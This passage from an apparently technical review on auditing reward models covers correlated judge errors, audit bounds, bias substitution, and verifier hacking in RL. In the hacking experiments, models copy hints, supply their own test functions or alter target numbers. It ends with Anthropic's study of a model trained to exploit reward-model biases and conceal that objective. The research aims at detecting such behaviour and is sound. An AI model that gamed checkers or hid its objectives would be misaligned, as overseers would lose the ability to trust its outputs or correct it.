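Language-model judges are not that similar, but they are far from independent. Hossain and colleagues measured an average error correlation of 0.56 between GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on RewardBench and 0.60 on PKU-SafeRLHF. Applying the formula to these averages, as if the three judges were alike, gives the estimates in the last column:

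| Comparisons | Actual accuracy | Error correlation | Accuracy estimated from agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 92% | 0.56 | 97% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 71% | 0.60 | 91% |

On the safety comparisons, an auditor relying on agreement would put the judges' error rate at 9% when it is 29%.

Using judges from different companies doesn't solve the problem. Hossain and colleagues found that errors correlated about as strongly across providers as within one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds that language models repeated nearly all of the confident errors made by a cheaper kind of grader.

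Adding judges helps less when their errors are correlated. A panel of n judges with an average error correlation of ρ is equivalent to about n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. For ten open-model judges with a correlation of 0.206, Hossain and colleagues get 3.5. If the auditor enters their votes as ten independent labels, the posterior's standard deviation is roughly 40% too small. Kohli's nine judges from seven model families were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges who all agreed would have been right 99.99% of the time. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) notes that a score based on how evenly a panel splits is the same whether a unanimous panel is right or wrong.

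Better ways of combining votes recover little of the accuracy lost to correlated errors. On one set of questions, a majority vote of independent judges as accurate as Kohli's would have reached about 94% accuracy, but the real panel reached 72%. Across the data sets, the method of Dawid and Skene and a vote weighted by accuracy closed at most 11% of such gaps, even with access to the correct labels. The size of the gap is somewhat uncertain because Kohli counts any departure from the human majority as an error, even on questions that divide people.

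Combining judges with different weaknesses can work better. When Hossain and colleagues added five open models to six frontier ones, the panel went from being equivalent to 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. The mixed panel's majority vote was the most accurate on the safety comparisons, at 71.3%. On RewardBench it reached 91.5%, below the 93.3% of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone, so having more independent judges doesn't guarantee a more accurate vote.

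Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure each judge's accuracy and the errors the judges share. The set can contain some mistakes. When they randomly flipped between 1% and 10% of the reference labels, their estimate of the correlation moved only from 0.208 to 0.226. The trusted labels must not come from another model of the same kind, because its errors would probably coincide with the judges' errors. An exact checker can supply the labels where one exists. Elsewhere, the auditor needs people who take the time to verify each answer.

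## What does a passed audit show?

An auditor draws 300 outputs at random, asks the oracle about each one, and finds no failures. A failure is an output on which the reward model's score contradicts the oracle. If 1% of all outputs were failures, the chance of finding none in 300 draws would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. The auditor can therefore conclude, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 labels with no failures, and lowering it to 0.01% would take about 30,000. A single failure among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

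The calculation needs no prior, feature map or model of how the oracle chooses, but it assumes that the oracle is correct and the outputs are independent. Suppose the 300 outputs are ten answers to each of 30 prompts, and the reward model tends to fail on all the answers to a prompt or on none. The auditor then has only 30 independent observations, and the bound rises to 9.5%. The sample must also be fresh. If a developer finds a failure, corrects the reward model and reruns the same 300 outputs, a clean result is weak evidence, because the developer saw those outputs when making the correction.

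The bound holds only for the audit distribution. If the auditor sampled short English questions, the bound gives no information about long documents, other languages or the outputs of a policy that has since changed. A reward posterior still predicts rewards for such texts, since any set of weights assigns them a reward, but those predictions depend on the features and the model of the judge being right.

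### How training enlarges a rare error

Training moves a policy's outputs towards the reward model's errors. Inverting the formula that recovers a reward from a trained policy gives the size of this shift. At the optimum, training multiplies each answer's probability under the reference policy by e^(score/τ), where τ is again the strength of the penalty, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

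Suppose one answer in a thousand from the reference policy has a fault that the oracle penalises by one point. The reward model scores these answers 10 and all others 0, which is the true reward of the others. With τ = 1, training multiplies the relative weight of the faulty answers by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, raising their share of the policy's answers from 0.1% to 96%. The reward model's average error on the reference policy's answers was 0.011 points, and an audit of 300 of those answers would have had a 74% chance of including no faulty ones.

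*Reward Bias Substitution* cites a general result of this kind from Fluri and colleagues, who showed in 2025 that a bound on a reward model's expected error cannot in general guarantee low regret, which is how much less true reward a policy earns than the best available policy.

A strong penalty does limit the damage. If the scores of answers to the same prompt never differ by more than S, training can multiply the probability of any answer by at most e^(S/τ). An auditor who has bounded the failure rate at 1% on the reference policy's own answers can bound it at e^(S/τ) per cent after training. With S/τ = 2, that is 7.4%, but training also can't make good answers more than 7.4 times as common. With the spread of 10 points in the example, the factor is 22,000, so the bound is useless.

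### Four cases that look the same

More labels would help in that example, because a large enough sample would contain some faulty answers. But no number of labels on the audit distribution can distinguish the four cases that *Reward Bias Substitution* uses in its proof. In each case, a developer finds that a reward model overvalues one feature, subtracts that feature from the score and wants to know whether the correction helped.

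The proof reduces each answer to three numbers, which can stand for length, confidence and quality. The true reward is quality. The reward model adds all three numbers, and the corrected version adds only confidence and quality. The three are independent on the audit distribution, so the audit shows that the score no longer depends on length and everything else is unchanged, as the developer hoped.

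The proof turns on what training does to features that the reward doesn't mention. A bonus for length makes a policy's answers longer, and it also shifts every feature that goes together with length in the reference policy's answers, in proportion to the correlation. Removing the bonus undoes these shifts. The four cases differ only in the reference policy's correlations. With τ = 1, the averages for the trained policy before and after the correction are as follows (the third row uses 0.1 for a correlation that the proof requires only to be small and positive):

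| Outcome of the correction | Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Average confidence | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0 | −0.5 | 1 → 1 | 0.5 → 1 |
| Success with a side effect | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 → 1 | 0.5 → 1 |
| Bias substitution | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.5 → 1 | 1.1 → 1 |
| Overcorrection | 0 | 0.5 | 1 → 1 | 1.5 → 1 |

In the last row, the reference policy's longer answers tend to be better, so the length bonus was raising quality by 0.5 and the correction removes that gain. In the top row, longer answers tend to be worse, so removing the bonus raises quality by the same amount. Whether the correction helps depends on this correlation between length and quality, which exists only in the reference policy's answers, so the audit can't detect it.

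The third row doesn't quite match its name, because confidence falls there, but the paper counts any change in another unwanted feature as substitution. If the correlation between length and confidence were −0.5, confidence would rise from 0.5 to 1 and the proof would still hold.

The proof also depends on the audited answers not coming from the reference policy. An auditor with unlimited answers from that policy would see the correlations, and could calculate the trained policy's average quality by weighting each answer by e^(score/τ). Reward model benchmarks usually can't do this because their answers come from a fixed pool. Even with answers from the reference policy, a sample of a few hundred makes the weighting unreliable, since almost all the weight may belong to a kind of answer that the sample doesn't contain.

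### A length penalty that made answers worse

The same paper includes an experiment in which a correction worked as intended on its target but harmed something else. The team trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a strong open reward model with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens and ran each setting with four random seeds.

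| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence the model expresses | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUROC of confidence for correctness | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the penalty, training had no effect on confidence or trivia accuracy, so the penalty caused the decline in trivia accuracy. The paper attributes this decline to the pressure to exploit the reward moving from length to confidence. That fits the numbers, but confidence rose by only 0.04, while accuracy fell by 15 points. Shorter answers may also have been less accurate for other reasons, such as leaving out steps that helped the model reach the right answer.

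The team then retested two published corrections for length on five reward models. One of them reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when answers to all prompts were pooled. Within individual prompts, however, it left the four strongest reward models with a negative correlation, which in three of them was larger in magnitude than the original. Only score differences within a prompt affect the policy, so the pooled correlation was the wrong measure.

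They also surveyed 30 published corrections. Five showed true reward falling in at least one setting, although for two of these the evidence came from the team's own retest. Twelve others reported improvements in the trained policy but didn't check whether other unwanted features had changed, and the remaining 13 didn't measure the effect on a trained policy. None of the 30 provided enough evidence to rule out substitution.

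### Labelling what the trained policy writes

A companion theorem in the paper proves that an auditor can distinguish the four cases by also measuring true reward and the unwanted features on the outputs of policies trained before and after the correction. This is nearly true by definition, since those measurements define the cases, but it is useful as a list of what to collect. The paper recommends using at least two reference policies from different model families and tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. It also recommends reporting the size of the scores, because doubling every score leaves all rankings unchanged but affects training as much as halving τ.

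Someone has to train a policy before the audit can begin. Best-of-N selection avoids most of that work. For each prompt, the auditor samples N answers from the reference policy and sends only the highest-scoring one to the oracle. In the example with one faulty answer in a thousand, the highest-scoring of 100 answers is faulty 9.5% of the time. Over 300 prompts, the auditor should find about 29 faults, compared with 0.3 in a plain sample of 300 answers. Both methods need 300 labels, but best-of-N selection also requires generating and scoring 30,000 answers.

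Best-of-N selection can find only faults that the reference policy already produces sometimes. A long training run can build up behaviour that was practically absent at the start, so the final policy needs its own sample. If the oracle finds no failure in 300 answers from the finished policy, the 1% bound applies to that policy on those prompts, but not to the next policy a developer trains with the same reward model.

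### What the training record can't reveal

When the reward comes from an automatic checker, a developer can't in general save on expensive labels by watching the training run for trouble instead. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, where "RLVR" stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They assume that the checker accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones, which they call hacks.

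Their argument compares two possible worlds with the same checker, one where every accepted answer is correct and one where some are wrong. Training uses only the checker's verdicts, so it runs identically in both worlds and leaves the same record of prompts, answers, verdicts, probabilities and gradients. Nothing computed from the record can therefore show which world produced it, and no adjustment based on the record is guaranteed to reduce wrong answers without also reducing correct ones. A person who reads the answers and understands the task may well spot the hacks, but is then acting as an oracle.

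In a simulated problem, Moya and colleagues also found that the outcome depended on how common hacks were at the start. When hacks initially made up 10% of accepted answers, both reward and correctness rose. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout. Hacks contribute to the training signal in proportion to their share of accepted answers, so they can reinforce their own growth. Even if an audit finds a small share of hacks early in training, that share may grow.

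Their remedy uses labels during training. At each step, they estimate the change to the policy that would most reduce the hacks found by the audit, remove the part that would alter the overall acceptance rate, and apply the rest. Accepted answers are either correct or hacks, so if the acceptance rate stays the same, any drop in hacks is matched by an equal rise in correct answers.

One experiment used Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model, which had to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules. The checker tested only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that began wrong but had the right last two digits, so a model that copied the hint would pass. Before reinforcement learning, the model was trained on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% hacks and 40% rejected answers.

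| Training | Correct answers on test prompts |
|---|---|
| Checker only | 2.2% |
| Checker, with every accepted answer audited | 97.2% |
| Checker, with a quarter of accepted answers audited | 95.2% |

The model trained on the checker alone passed the check 99.4% of the time, so almost everything it wrote was a hack. The result for partial auditing is encouraging but probably makes the method look better than it is. The guarantee assumes that the audited hacks include every hack the policy produces, which auditing only a quarter can't ensure. That hardly matters in this task, because nearly all the hacks are presumably copies of the hint and any sample of them points in the same direction. If a model had many unrelated ways to fool a checker, a sample could miss some of them.

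### Where to spend a limited number of labels

The mutual-information rule chooses pairs by how much their labels should reveal about the reward. During training, the auditor may care more about how much each label changes the policy. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) works out the value of a label by this second measure for GRPO.

GRPO raises the probability of an answer if its reward is above the average of its group, a set of answers to the same prompt. The size of the increase depends on the answer's advantage, which depends on the rewards of the other answers. In a group of 16 where one answer passes by cheating and 15 fail, the cheating answer has an advantage of 3.75. If four answers pass, each has an advantage of 1.68, and if twelve pass, 0.56. If all 16 pass, the advantage is 0. A label that exposes a hack is therefore most valuable in a group with few passing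 answers, so the method audits whole groups, starting with those that have the fewest passes, until it has used up its budget.

The penalty for a hack also matters. Li and colleagues used programming problems in which a passing answer earns 3.5 points and an ordinary failure earns 0.5. If the auditor also gives hacks 0.5, every answer in a group of four hacks and twelve failures has the same reward, and the policy learns nothing from the group. Li and colleagues instead gave hacks −2.5, which is as far below 0.5 as 3.5 is above it. In such a group, this pushes the policy away from hacking as strongly as a reward of 3.5 would push it toward hacking.

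The experiments began with a model based on Qwen3-4B that was already cheating in 24% of its answers by supplying its own test function for the grader to run. Auditing the groups with the fewest passes brought cheating close to zero within about ten steps in all three runs. With the same penalty and budget rule, auditing groups in random order left cheating at 36% to 52% late in training and used about twice as many labels. Auditing individual answers at random did slightly worse.

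In a second task, an arithmetic game in which the model can cheat by changing the target number, the method used 28% as many labels as a full audit because its budget was set in advance at 28% of passing answers. Accuracy on new problems still stayed within about two points of the full audit's.

This way of choosing labels is poor for measuring how common cheating is. If all 16 answers to a prompt cheat in the same way, none of them gains an advantage over the others, so the method audits that group last and may never reach it. Sakib and colleagues wanted an accurate estimate of what a full audit would show, so they gave priority to groups with many passes.

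### Weighting labels by their chance of selection

An auditor who labels suspicious outputs more often than ordinary ones can still estimate the overall failure rate by dividing each failure found by the probability of having audited it. Suppose a policy has written 10,000 outputs, and the reward posterior is wide on 500 of them. The auditor labels half of those 500 and 1% of the rest, 345 outputs in all, and finds 50 failures among the suspicious outputs and one among the ordinary ones. Each suspicious failure stands for two, and the ordinary one stands for a hundred:

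50 / 0.5 + 1 / 0.01 = 200 failures, or 2% of all outputs

Without the weights, the failure rate would appear to be 51 out of 345, or 14.8%. The weighted estimate is right on average but noisy. It would have been 1% if the auditor had found no ordinary failures, and 3% if the auditor had found two. Its standard error is about 1 percentage point, compared with 0.75 for 345 labels chosen completely at random, but the auditor has 51 failures to study instead of about seven.

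The audit is weakest on the ordinary outputs. Even if all 95 of the labelled ones had been sound, the failure rate among the others could still have been as high as 3.1% at 95% confidence, or about 295 failures. If the posterior is confident and wrong about a shortcut, the shortcut would remain undetected among these outputs.

The noise matters even more when the weighted labels are used for training. In the arithmetic game, a passing answer earned 1.2 points and the intended reward for a hack was −0.8. With a 28% chance of auditing each answer, a hack that the auditor caught had to receive −5.94 for the average reward for hacks to equal −0.8. Training with these weights suppressed cheating, but accuracy on new problems ended 6 to 12 points lower than when training audited the groups with the fewest passes. With a correction applied to whole groups, it ended 8 to 11.5 points lower. Li and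 colleagues attribute the losses to random variation in the updates.

Their analysis includes another cause that affects the weights on individual answers. GRPO often divides advantages by the spread of rewards in the group, and one extreme reward then dominates that spread. Every other answer gets nearly the same small positive advantage, including any hack the auditor missed. The average update therefore differs from the one a full audit would have produced.

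### Tests for named weaknesses

*Reward Auditor* starts from a list of suspected weaknesses, covering ten kinds of change to the text. Some imitate careless users, for example with typing errors, and others imitate a different style of answer. For each kind, the auditor takes pairs of answers with known preferences and computes the reward model's confidence in the preferred answer before and after the change. A reward model is "suitable" for that kind of change if its average confidence falls by no more than a margin m that the auditor chooses.

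To test whether a fall could be due to chance, the auditor randomly flips the signs of the before-and-after differences many times and counts how often the result is as extreme as the real one. The reward model fails if the fall is statistically significant and the effect size, which is the average fall divided by the standard deviation of the differences, is greater than m.

If a reward model were perfectly robust and the tests were independent, testing ten weaknesses at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm in about 40% of audits. *Reward Auditor* therefore adjusts the thresholds with a version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the weaknesses reported. This makes real weaknesses somewhat easier to miss, and in a safety audit a missed weakness is usually worse than a false alarm.

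A pass is also weaker evidence than a failure. Suppose the average confidence falls by 0.08, with a standard deviation of 0.25, and m is 0.1. With 25 pairs, the fall isn't significant (p is about 0.06), so the reward model passes, although the data are consistent with a true fall as large as 0.17. With 400 pairs and the same average fall, the reward model fails. To make a pass stronger evidence, an auditor should require evidence that the fall is smaller than m.

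The example also shows that the definition of suitability is inconsistent with the decision rule. The definition compares m with the fall in confidence, which is 0.08, so the reward model is suitable. The decision rule compares m with the effect size, which is 0.32, so with 400 pairs the same reward model is unsuitable.

The paper's plain-language summary reports that many popular reward models are surprisingly fragile under these everyday variations. A significant fall in confidence on 400 pairs is good evidence of real weaknesses. But the test compares a reward model only with itself, before and after a change. If the model is confidently wrong about a subject in both versions, its confidence doesn't fall and the test doesn't detect the error.

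### Exact guarantees and what they assume

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, ask whether passing a short test can prove that an agent's values match a person's. They count an agent as exactly aligned if its behaviour is the best possible under the person's reward in every situation in the environment.

A tester can verify exact alignment if the agent is rational, meaning that it always chooses what is best under some reward of its own, and if its reward and the person's are weighted sums of the same known features. The tester can do this by asking for the agent's weights, its rewards for particular states, its estimates of future reward or its preferences between courses of action.

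A few questions can be enough. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers: a short correct one, a correct one padded by two units of length, and a wrong one padded by three. The person prefers the short correct answer. An agent with weights for quality and length will always choose that answer if it prefers it to each of the other two. Preferring it to the padded correct answer means the agent's weight on length is negative, and preferring it to the wrong answer means its weight on quality is more than three times its weight on length. The tester needs to ask only about these two preferences, and the same two questions work for every rational agent with these features. By comparison, 300 clean outputs are still consistent with a 1% failure rate.

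The guarantee holds only for the environment the test covers. An agent with a weight of −0.1 on quality and −0.1 on length passes both questions, because its penalty on length is large enough to make the short correct answer score highest of these three. If the prompt also allowed a short wrong answer, the agent would choose that one. Brown and colleagues address this by showing that if the tester can design the test environments, two can be enough to verify alignment across an infinite family of environments.

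They also prove that exact verification is impossible if the tester can only observe which actions the agent takes. One reason is that an agent that values nothing is indifferent between all its options, so it could choose correctly during the test and differently afterwards. An auditor who can only sample a language model's outputs is in the same position.

A reward model is easier to test than a policy, since it returns a score for any text the auditor submits. The person's reward is harder to obtain, because people can't write down their weights. Brown and colleagues suggest inferring it from the person's answers and generating the test from that, which gives high confidence instead of certainty. The auditor could do this by drawing many sets of weights from a reward posterior and checking whether the reward model prefers the same answers as nearly all of them do. The test would still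 miss any property that the features leave out.

### Behaviour that training never rewarded

The methods above test cases that someone sampled or thought of. In its study of hidden objectives, Anthropic built a model whose behaviour extended to cases that training had never rewarded. The team invented 52 biases for reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even when it doesn't suit the dish. They trained a language model on artificial documents that described these biases as real research findings. They then rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of the biases, but not the other five.

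The trained model also exploited the five held-out biases much more often than before, and it acted on biases it had never read about in training. In one test, the team gave it several news articles, one of which reported that reward models had recently been found to prefer blocks of code, and asked about an unrelated article. The model sometimes put an unnecessary code block in its answer. To check whether it was just following any suggestion, the team also tried articles about the preferences of other groups, such as mathematicians, and the effect was smaller. The version trained without the artificial documents exploited the held-out biases much less. The model had apparently learned to do whatever it believed reward models score highly.

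An audit from labels could examine every output from the reinforcement-learning stage, find the 47 rewarded biases and still miss the other five. Inferring the reward from the model's behaviour would have a similar limit. A weighted sum of text features can represent a bonus for chocolate in recipes, but it can't represent a rule that depends on what the model has read about reward models. The posterior could be narrow and accurate on every audit prompt and still fail to predict the model's behaviour after it reads a new article.

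Anthropic also asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them how it had been trained. Three teams received its weights and a sample of its training data, and all three found the source of the behaviour, taking between 1.5 and 31 researcher-hours. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its answers. It spent more than 70 researcher-hours without finding the source and identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours.

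The training data probably made the difference, since one of the successful teams didn't use the weights. The game may have been unusually easy for teams with the data, because the artificial documents stated the biases outright, and unusually hard for the fourth team, because the model had been trained to conceal its objective. The fourth team's failure shows that auditors can search for 70 hours and find nothing even when a model has a hidden objective, but one team's result can't show how often an audit from outputs alone would miss one.
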